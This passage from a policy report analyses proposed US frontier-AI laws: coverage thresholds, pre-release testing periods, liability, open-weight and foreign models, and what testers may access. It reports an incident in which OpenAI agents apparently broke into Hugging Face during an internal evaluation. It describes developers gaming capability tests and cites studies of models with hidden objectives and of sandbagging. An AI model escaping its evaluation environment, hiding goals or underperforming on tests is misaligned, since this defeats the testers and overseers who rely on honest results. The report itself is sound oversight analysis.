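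Review also delays defenders. A month's delay keeps a model that finds software flaws from a bank's security team as well as from criminals, and it may help the criminals if they already have another model that is nearly as good. The cybersecurity experts who asked the government to restore Fable 5 in June made a similar argument. Lehane uses his colleague Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited time defenders have to strengthen critical systems with frontier AI before powerful attack tools become widespread. He cites this window to urge Congress to act soon, but it is also a reason to avoid a long review.

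A drafter can reduce this harm by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as the June executive order envisages with its "trusted partners". Large banks and power companies would probably be selected, but a small-town water utility probably wouldn't. The harm also depends heavily on the length of the delay. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency 21 days with a model before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That delay would do modest harm if the review ended on time, but much more if officials could keep extending it.

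The shortage of skilled staff is a harder objection to answer. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, that private companies own nearly 80% of global AI computing power, and that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories building them. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year won't change this. If Congress ordered an agency to test every covered model and the agency couldn't do it well, developers would face delays and the public would get assurances that meant little.

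Hatheway draws a different conclusion from these figures and wants a network of independent institutes with their own computing resources and stable funding. She cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as a partial example. METR also shows how hard independence is to achieve, since it relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for pre-release access and receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. The shortage therefore seems a stronger reason to fund testers before the duty takes effect than to have no duty. Without a duty, developers could cancel the testing, which would make it hard for the agency to recruit people to do it.

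Large companies may also shape rules that burden their smaller rivals. They can afford lobbyists and compliance departments, and a requirement that costs every company $20 million hurts a small one far more. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's requests include mandatory evaluations of a model's alignment before deployment, which check whether the model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI already introduced such a check for its Astra model before wider use inside the company. The requirement may still be a good one, but it would cost OpenAI less than a competitor that had to start from nothing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed a draft of the White House framework and submitted edits in late July, according to Politico's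 account in Fortune, although a White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the sponsors of the main House bill all say they would spare small companies by setting thresholds for size or spending. That would protect a startup making an appointment-booking assistant, but perhaps not the startups most likely to challenge OpenAI and other incumbents. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold his company favours. WIRED disagreed, saying that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and that a handful of promising startups arguably could meet the threshold.

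Finally, an official who can delay a release can use that power to punish a company for criticising the president, refusing a military contract or backing a rival candidate. The official could always cite safety as the reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned of this risk, which it calls "weaponization". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in March makes the fear reasonable.

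Supporters of a statute can answer that officials already have this power and that a statute could limit it by requiring written reasons and letting a judge review them. That is right about the June order, but a licensing system would also give officials a chance to use this power at every release, including many they would otherwise have ignored. The objection is therefore much stronger against a licence than against a duty to give access. Under Warner's bill, the government could examine a model but could not withhold approval, so a hostile official could cause trouble and perhaps leak secrets but couldn't keep the product off the market.

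### Liability after harm, or disclosure alone

Under a liability law, a developer could release its model without permission but would have to pay if the model caused harm. The developer usually knows its model better than any official does, and liability would give it a reason to use that knowledge. The government wouldn't need to staff a testing agency, and officials couldn't delay a release. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking by those agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

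Liability suits some dangers better than others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, everyone knew who the victim was and whose agents had done it, so a court could have worked out the damages in the ordinary way. But suppose a stranger jailbreaks a model, gets help with a virus and shuts down a city's hospitals. The hospitals would have to find out which model the attacker used and prove that it made a difference. The developer would argue that the attacker deliberately defeated its safeguards. Even if the hospitals won, the losses might exceed what the company could pay, and compensation would not bring back patients who had died. Developers would also not learn which precautions were sufficient until a court ruled, possibly years after release.

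Disclosure laws require a developer to explain what it does but mostly let it choose its own precautions. The main examples, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, call for published safety frameworks, transparency reports, and reports of safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their details differ. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadlines depend on the incident's severity. These laws are fairly slow to go out of date because they don't prescribe tests, and a small office can check whether a company has filed a report.

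A company can comply with such a law by publishing a poor plan and following it, and readers cannot independently check the results it reports. Anthropic favoured disclosure in 2025 but has changed its mind. Fernandez told WIRED that these measures are "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems, citing the growth in capabilities.

Congress could combine these approaches by requiring disclosure from every frontier developer, requiring testing of the few most capable models, and keeping liability for harms that still occur. Whether testing is worth adding depends mainly on how likely a model is to cause harm that nobody can repair or trace. If that is very unlikely, disclosure and liability would probably be enough, and they would avoid most of the objections to a gatekeeper. If it is a real possibility, someone outside the company needs to test the model before release, because a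 lawsuit would come too late and the company's published plan may be wrong.

### What companies, campaigners and politicians want

Anthropic's June framework goes further than most company proposals. It would require developers to test for catastrophic risks, disclose their findings and be accountable to an agency "with the authority to act on the results". Governments could block a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the rules would cover Anthropic, and that the company has used this position before to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight.

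On 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that "the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He called for common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not explicitly propose letting an official block a release. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills and admitted that it had not supported some of them before.

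Both companies have money at stake. They were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its call, as The Business Times noted, and investors tend to prefer one predictable federal law to different laws in each state. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after its agents' escapes. These motives don't make the proposals bad or insincere, but they give a drafter reason to check how each proposal would burden the company's rivals and what it leaves out.

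President Trump treated the companies' requests as absurd and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 14 September he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", a remark quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The executives presumably expect to survive the rules they propose, so his question doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. Trump signed the voluntary Accord two weeks later and has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

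The organisations that wrote to the Senate on 16 September asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, and to require independent audits. They also asked for a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. They disagree with OpenAI less about whether to have a law than about who should write the standards and whether states may exceed them. Some campaigners would go much further. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

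Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, once described official guidance on AI as "something out of Orwell", and IAPP summarised his view of testing regimes as unnecessary at best and harmful at worst. By September, however, he was negotiating a safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate negotiators' draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as companies have long wanted, which may help explain its appeal to Republicans.

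### The federal bills in December 2026

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest to be assessed by licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. Trade groups including the Business Software Alliance supported that draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO criticised its limits on state law, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

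House leaders referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the November elections Trahan began to rework the bill. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, and she considered advancing it without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models, and would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The July version would displace more state law by barring new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according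 to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

Other proposals are narrower or more drastic:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access to frontier models before release.
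- Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch that the company itself controls; Paul's objection stopped him from fast-tracking it through the Senate on 16 September.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to write standards for the secure use of AI agents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

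Anthropic's framework is a company proposal, not a bill, although its power to block deployments resembles the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

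Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Democrats will control the committees, but they will still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and many more in both chambers to override a veto. Among voters, though, majorities of both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI (53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats in an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites). That result doesn't show which legal duties they would accept.

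A compromise seems possible. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

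The same report found that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should displace state ones. States may settle part of the question first. In September, California's governor signed two of the bills OpenAI had endorsed, which create a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI systems. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common rules that Congress later adopts. As states pass more such laws, a federal bill that overrides them would have to offer more in return.

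## Deciding which developers and models the law covers

Nearly everyone who wants a federal law on frontier AI wants it to cover the few developers whose models could contribute to a catastrophe and exempt the thousands of companies that build ordinary products on those models. A definition that separates the two groups is hard to write. Drafters have used the computing power that went into a model, its developer's revenue or spending, its test scores, and an official's decision that the law should cover it. Any one of these criteria will miss some dangerous developers and burden some harmless ones, so most bills combine at least two.

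### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

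Developers can work this out before they start, because they have to budget for the computers. A regulator can check the answer against the developer's records. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders without those records can only guess at most of these quantities. The bill also covers a company that has "initiated" such a training run, so a developer can come under it before its model is finished.

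Compute measures how much effort went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A company can also stay under the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by having the finished model work longer on each question, since operations performed in use don't count as training. The bill includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. It doesn't mention compute used to generate training data, so a developer near the threshold could argue that this doesn't count toward the total.

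The test can also cover a model that cost a lot to train but can't do much harm. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by covering only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and have general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks. The Act would not cover a huge weather-forecasting model. But as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold.

To account for cheaper chips, the bill lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds by regulation. The official must consider raising them at least every two years but cannot lower them. This is odd, because the same section requires the official to consider more efficient algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If someone used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that could design a pathogen, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover that model.

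If a regulator can only raise the coverage threshold, it can't gradually extend its authority to small companies. Anthropic's framework is looser: an agency reviews the criteria at least once a year, subject to procedural and judicial limits on its discretion. A drafter could also let the agency lower the threshold, but require it to publish evidence that models below the old threshold are dangerous.

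### Revenue and research spending

Financial thresholds mostly show whether a developer can afford to comply. A regulator can check them against audited accounts, which is easier than reconstructing a training run. The FRONTIER Act uses them to sort frontier developers into tiers, and each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

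| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion in AI development spending | House bill |
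| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Company proposal |
| California's SB 53, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual gross revenue above $500 million | In force |
| Utah's HB 286, heaviest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least $500 million a year | Failed in 2026 |
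| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | House bill |

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and have an outside auditor check them every year. Only very large developers would need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation.

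These are the July figures. Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors' first draft, in June, set its main threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

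The bill and Anthropic's proposal are hard to compare directly because they use different time periods. Spread evenly over 36 months, the bill's thresholds for its large tier are about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. Both are well below Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic's test would exempt some fairly well-funded laboratories that the bill would place in its large tier. The bill's compute threshold, however, is ten times higher than Anthropic's. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has since shared a private draft bill based on its framework with members of Congress.

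Whether a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds or only one matters more than the amounts. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because it would not have $50 million in revenue. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Amodei wrote that it exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic supported the exemption to protect startups. Covering developers that meet either threshold would close this gap and still exempt startups with little money.

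Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to California's law. Utah's bill would have used much the same criteria for coverage, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Companies can also reduce the totals on paper. The bill counts AI spending whether a company books it as an expense or as an investment, so changing the category doesn't lower the total. But a laboratory that receives free computing time from a data-centre owner in return for a minority stake could argue that it never "paid or incurred" the cost. A company might also divide its research among several firms, so the bill adds up the figures for affiliates.

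However, its definition of an affiliate needs fixing because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". A company that owns a laboratory directly could argue that the two are not affiliates. A court might well reject that argument, but adding "directly or" to the definition would prevent it.

A financial test based on sales of one system may leave out new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if it is offered to others and earned its operator $500 million in the prior year. A new model has no prior-year sales, so unless regulators treat it as part of an older product, the bill might not cover it in its first year, when people know least about it.

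The bill would not cover unreleased models, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model and began during an internal evaluation. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes structured testing.

### Measured capability

A capability test measures what a model can do. Officials might give a model 50 simulated company networks to attack, and the law would cover any model that broke into at least ten without human help. This is much closer to what the law is meant to control, and it would still work if dangerous models became cheap to train. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense over time for this reason.

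Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. A developer could run a short standard test and report the score, with a full examination only for models that do well. But the developer would then have a reason to run the short test badly. It could use weak prompts, withhold the software tools that hackers normally use, or train the model to fail questions that look like the test. Audits and occasional repeat tests by the government would make this riskier for the developer.

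A model's score can also change after release. A model that scored just under the threshold might perform much better once a customer connects it to better tools. A law based on capability therefore has to specify which tools testers may use and when a developer must test again.

A capability test can also cover companies that nobody had in mind. A ten-person security firm could build a small model that excels at finding flaws in one kind of software, and it might score higher than a general model that cost a thousand times as much. If the small model is dangerous, the government may have good reason to examine it. But the firm could hardly afford the paperwork designed for OpenAI, so a capability test works better if a small company's only duty is to let officials examine its model.

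### Official designation

Under designation, an official decides which models are covered. The June executive order takes this approach for its voluntary reviews, with the director of the National Security Agency applying a classified benchmark. According to the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

An official could designate a surprising new model in a day, while an agency might need a year to change a numerical threshold. Designation is also hard to evade by careful accounting, although a developer can release a model before officials notice it or lobby them not to designate it. Officials may also designate a harmless model because its developer has angered someone influential, and a secret standard makes that hard to prove.

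A company can work out for itself whether its training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but it has to ask the government whether its model meets a benchmark it hasn't seen, possibly after spending a year building the product. IAPS, an AI policy institute, pointed out that the order also doesn't explain which factors will decide the threshold or how much of them officials will publish. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the covered models among the unclear points.

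The threshold for review can be public even if the tests stay secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with the detailed benchmarks kept classified. A company would then know when to expect a review, but not whether it would do well.

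A statute could combine the tests by using compute or spending to decide which developers must report and put their models through a short capability test, then using the results to decide which developers face the heavier duties. An official could add a model that fell below the thresholds but would have to give written reasons based on published criteria. This would be more complicated than any single threshold, but a company wrongly included at the first step would face a short test instead of a full audit.

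### Five invented developers

The effects of these choices are easier to see with examples. The five companies below are invented, and their annual figures have stayed the same for three years:

- **Alder** is a large US laboratory. It trained a closed model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $10 billion a year and spends $8 billion a year on AI development.
- **Birch** is a US laboratory with rich investors and no revenue. It used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $4 billion a year and so far uses its model only inside the company.
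- **Cedar** is a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. It used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $600 million.
- **Dogwood** is a US firm that adapts Cedar's model for hospitals. It added only 10²³ operations, earns $700 million a year from AI and spends $100 million.
- **Elm** is a US cloud company that hosts other developers' models and trains none. It earns $60 billion a year.

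Suppose tests show that all the models involved, including Dogwood's adapted one, could help a criminal attack a power grid.

| Developer | Compute above 10²⁶ | FRONTIER Act tier | Anthropic's framework | Capability test | Designation under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Very large | Covered | Covered | Likely, but it has to ask |
| Birch | Yes | Lowest | Covered through spending | Covered | Possible, but it has to ask |
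| Cedar | Yes | Large | Not covered | Covered | Apparently not |
| Dogwood | Only if Cedar's training counts | Lowest or none | Covered only if Cedar's training counts | Covered | Unclear |
| Elm | No | None | Not covered | Only if the law covers hosts | Unclear |

Birch is the most worrying case for the FRONTIER Act. It spends $12 billion over three years, more than the very large tier requires, but it never leaves the lowest tier. The bill requires a public report when a developer deploys a model to others, and Birch hasn't deployed one. Only large developers have to send the government regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Birch would still have to report a serious incident, but before one happened the government might know very little about its model.

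Whether the bill covers Dogwood depends on an unclear sentence, which counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If Cedar's operations count towards Dogwood's total, Dogwood has made a frontier model with very little work of its own, and so has a hospital that fine-tunes the same model on its records. If only a company's own operations count, Dogwood can remove every safeguard from Cedar's model and have no duties under the bill. Saxena reports that companies using only other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements, but even the bill's lowest tier covers only companies that have trained a frontier model.

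Both readings have drawbacks. Congress could instead make a company that adapts a model responsible for its own changes. Dogwood would have no duty if it only taught the model medical terminology, but it would have to test the result if it weakened the safeguards or substantially increased a dangerous capability.

The bill gives Elm no ordinary duties. That makes sense when Alder is already responsible for the model Elm hosts, but less so for Cedar's model, because Elm may be the only company in the chain that a US court can easily reach.

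### Models with published weights

Cedar can't recall copies of its model that other people have downloaded. Those people can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so Cedar's safeguards protect the public only from users who leave them in place. A drafter should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and ask what the model could do without them.

The FRONTIER Act does not exempt open-weight models. If a developer first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights, the bill can treat publication as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report, including any risk assessments. But the developer may publish that report at the same time as the weights, so officials might learn of an alarming capability only once the model was available to everybody. The law should require developers to meet their duties some time before they publish weights,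 because the timing of a duty matters more in this case than its exact contents.

The bill's emergency orders would also have limited effect once a model's weights are published. An order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the named model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Elm could be bound if it hosted the model under a contract with Cedar. If Elm had simply downloaded the weights, it could argue that it was acting alone. A student running a copy at home would almost certainly not be bound.

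Open-weight models have benefits, and some people would rather exempt them from the law. University researchers can study them closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. A law that required every developer to monitor its users would in effect ban publishing weights, since a developer like Cedar doesn't know who its users are. But an exemption would let a developer skip testing before it publishes weights, which it can't undo. It would make more sense to cover large open-weight models and adjust the duties that depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model.

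The effect of a rule that covers only closed models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill six months after the best closed models. Even a complete ban on closed models with that skill would keep it from attackers for only about six months, because they could then download an open-weight model that had it. A 30-day review would by itself delay attackers by only one month. Defenders would get the other five months only if the closed model's safeguards held after release. If the lag were two weeks, attackers could download an equally skilled open-weight model about halfway through the review, and the rest of the review would not delay them.

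The lag also differs between tasks. For the software flaws at issue in June, it may have been close to zero, since Anthropic says the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them too. The delay could also be longer than the simple calculation suggests if open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models, because holding back a closed model would then hold back their models too. Congress could order CAISI to measure the lag on several dangerous tasks each year, so that officials would know how much time a review gains.

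### Developers in other countries

The FRONTIER Act applies to any frontier developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", with no exception for foreign companies. Cedar would probably be covered if Americans could download its model. But if Cedar has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, it could ignore an official's demand. Large developers would have to register and list their US offices, but the bill does not require a foreign company to appoint a US representative who can receive legal papers. That requirement would be easy to add, but it would work only on companies with some reason to cooperate.

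Access to American customers is one such reason. If Cedar sells subscriptions in the United States, Congress can make testing a condition of selling them. A company with $150 million of American sales may well accept a month of testing to keep them. A company that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere would lose much less by refusing.

Congress could also forbid US cloud companies and model-sharing platforms to offer a covered model whose developer hasn't met its duties. The FRONTIER Act already requires the under secretary to publish a list of registered large developers, and Elm could check that list before offering a model. Many American businesses would rather rent a model from a cloud company than buy the expensive computers needed to run it. The rule would therefore keep an untested model out of most of them and give Cedar a commercial reason to have it tested. It wouldn't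 stop a foreign intelligence service or a determined criminal from downloading the weights abroad. Customers already using the model would need time to switch.

Federal agencies could also refuse to buy products built on untested models, and could ask their contractors to do the same. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set such rules for their own purchases. Procurement rules are comparatively easy to enforce because the seller wants the contract, but they don't affect a developer that has no interest in selling to the government, directly or through a contractor.

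The United States can also make it harder for foreign developers to train a powerful model. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to Lau and colleagues. An updated bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. These measures may slow a laboratory down, but they don't let anyone test the model it eventually publishes.

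The administration's voluntary framework apparently isn't meant to cover these companies. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, citing Politico, reports that the framework would cover only top-tier products from US developers, and people who attended the August briefing said that it covered only closed models. Cedar would be outside it on both grounds. A statute could at least cover the American companies that host Cedar's model, even if Cedar never answered a letter.

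## Writing the duty to give access before release

If Congress passed a one-sentence law requiring developers to let outsiders test a model before release, lawyers could argue for years about what nearly every word meant. Drafters have to specify which event counts as release, who the testers are, how long they get and what they may see. The law also has to protect the developer's secrets and ensure the findings reach someone who can use them.

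Two federal bills take very different approaches to access. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA a working copy of each frontier model 21 days before release. The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors and assessors regular access to the larger developers' records, staff and systems, but it sets no testing period before release.

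### The event that starts the clock

Under Warner's bill, the 21 days end when a developer "introduces" a frontier model "into interstate or foreign commerce". The bill doesn't define that phrase. Selling subscriptions to the public surely counts. Lending the model to ten banks for a free trial probably counts too, though a company could argue otherwise. Using the model only inside the company probably doesn't count.

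The FRONTIER Act defines deployment more precisely, as making a model available to a third party unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The exception is sensible because sending a model to a tester would otherwise count as deployment. But a developer could give a new model to 300 business customers, ask for their comments and call this an evaluation. To prevent that, the law could forbid evaluators from using the model for their ordinary work.

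Either trigger may come too late. A test due three weeks before public release might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during an internal evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally report on internal use every three months. A model could do a lot of work in that time, and a report wouldn't let anyone test the model.

Testing every internal version would be impractical, since a laboratory may produce a new one every few days. The duty could instead begin when a developer first lets a covered model work outside an isolated computing environment. The developer would then notify the testers and give them access, and a minimum number of days would still have to pass before the first outside customer got the model. This would often give testers several more weeks without delaying the release.

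### How long the testers get

Some companies had pushed for a 14-day review before Trump cut the 90 days in his draft order to 30, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey calls the cut a "minor win" for the industry and says the order is otherwise much like earlier drafts. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

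These periods are easier to judge against how quickly new models replace old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into a capabilities index. The median time a model stays at the top of that index is about seven weeks.

| Proposal | Days | Share of 49 days |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' request, May 2026 | 14 | 29% |
| Warner's bill | 21 | 43% |
| Signed executive order (maximum) | 30 | 61% |
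| AI Safety Board bill | 45 | 92% |
| Draft executive order, May 2026 | 90 | 184% |

The burden on developers is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and needs until 1 April to build its safeguards and prepare its servers. Officials can test the model during March without delaying its release. But they would be testing an unfinished system, and a classifier added in the last week would get no outside test. The law could address this by letting testers examine the model's abilities early and reserving the last ten days for testing its safeguards.

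A delay that applies to everyone also preserves the order of releases. If two rivals finish their models seven weeks apart and each waits 30 days, they still release them seven weeks apart, and the earlier one keeps its seven weeks at the top. Developers lose ground only to competitors the law does not cover, such as a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. Customers get the better model 30 days later. Stays at the top also varied considerably around the median, and half lasted seven weeks or less, though a model can keep earning money after another overtakes it.

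The comparison also doesn't show how long good testing takes. Two weeks may be enough to run automated hacking tests and have a few specialists attack the safeguards. But a study that gives novices laboratory tasks, with and without a model's help, can take months. Developers wouldn't tolerate a period long enough for a new study of that kind on every model, so testers will have to rely partly on earlier results.

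According to ITPro, the 90-day draft was also meant to give the Pentagon time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. Testers might need a week to find that a model can break into a common banking program, while the banks might need three months to fix the program. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix one. If a single period has to cover both testing and repairs, every developer must wait long enough for the slowest repair, even if its own model found no flaws. It would be better to set a short testing period for every covered model and treat any further wait as a restriction on release, with the evidence and appeals that such a restriction requires.

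The testing period also needs a definite end. Under Warner's bill, a developer that breaks the access rule owes a fine for each day its model is available without the NSA's security guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. A company that handed over its model two days late could keep owing fines while it waited for the agency. The drafter could give testers two days to report any missing files, then end the period on a fixed date whether or not they have finished testing.

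### What the testers may see

Testers with query access can send a model requests as a customer would. They can't learn much about the model's abilities from a failed attack, since the safeguards may have blocked it or the prompts may have been poor. They learn more from a successful attack, because it shows that a customer could do the same thing.

| Access | What the testers get | What they can conclude |
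|---|---|---|
| Query access | The product as customers will use it | Whether particular attacks get past the safeguards |
| Safeguards switched off | A version without classifiers and, if possible, without trained refusals | Roughly what the model can do if its safeguards fail |
| Internals and training records | Weights, internal activity, training data and logs | Whether the model hides abilities, pursues unintended goals or saw the test questions in training |

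Experiments support giving testers more than query access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. However, the experiment had only four teams, and the researchers had planted the objective partly through training documents, which made searching those documents unusually useful.

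UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports less encouraging results on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team fine-tuned five models, some of them to sandbag, and another team couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. Querying the models failed when a sandbagger imitated a weaker model convincingly. Training on a single correct example of the task did bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models as well. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can therefore estimate its abilities better, even if they can't prove that it was sandbagging.

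Each of the federal bills omits something. Warner's bill covers weights, configuration files, runtimes and the software libraries needed to run the model. With these, the NSA could train away the model's refusals and see what it can do. But the list leaves out training data, access to staff and classifiers, which are usually separate programs. The NSA could claim the classifiers because the bill's definition of a frontier model includes systems that combine several models. A developer could reply that the main model runs without them. If the developer won, the NSA would know how dangerous the bare model was but couldn't test the classifiers, the product's main protection.

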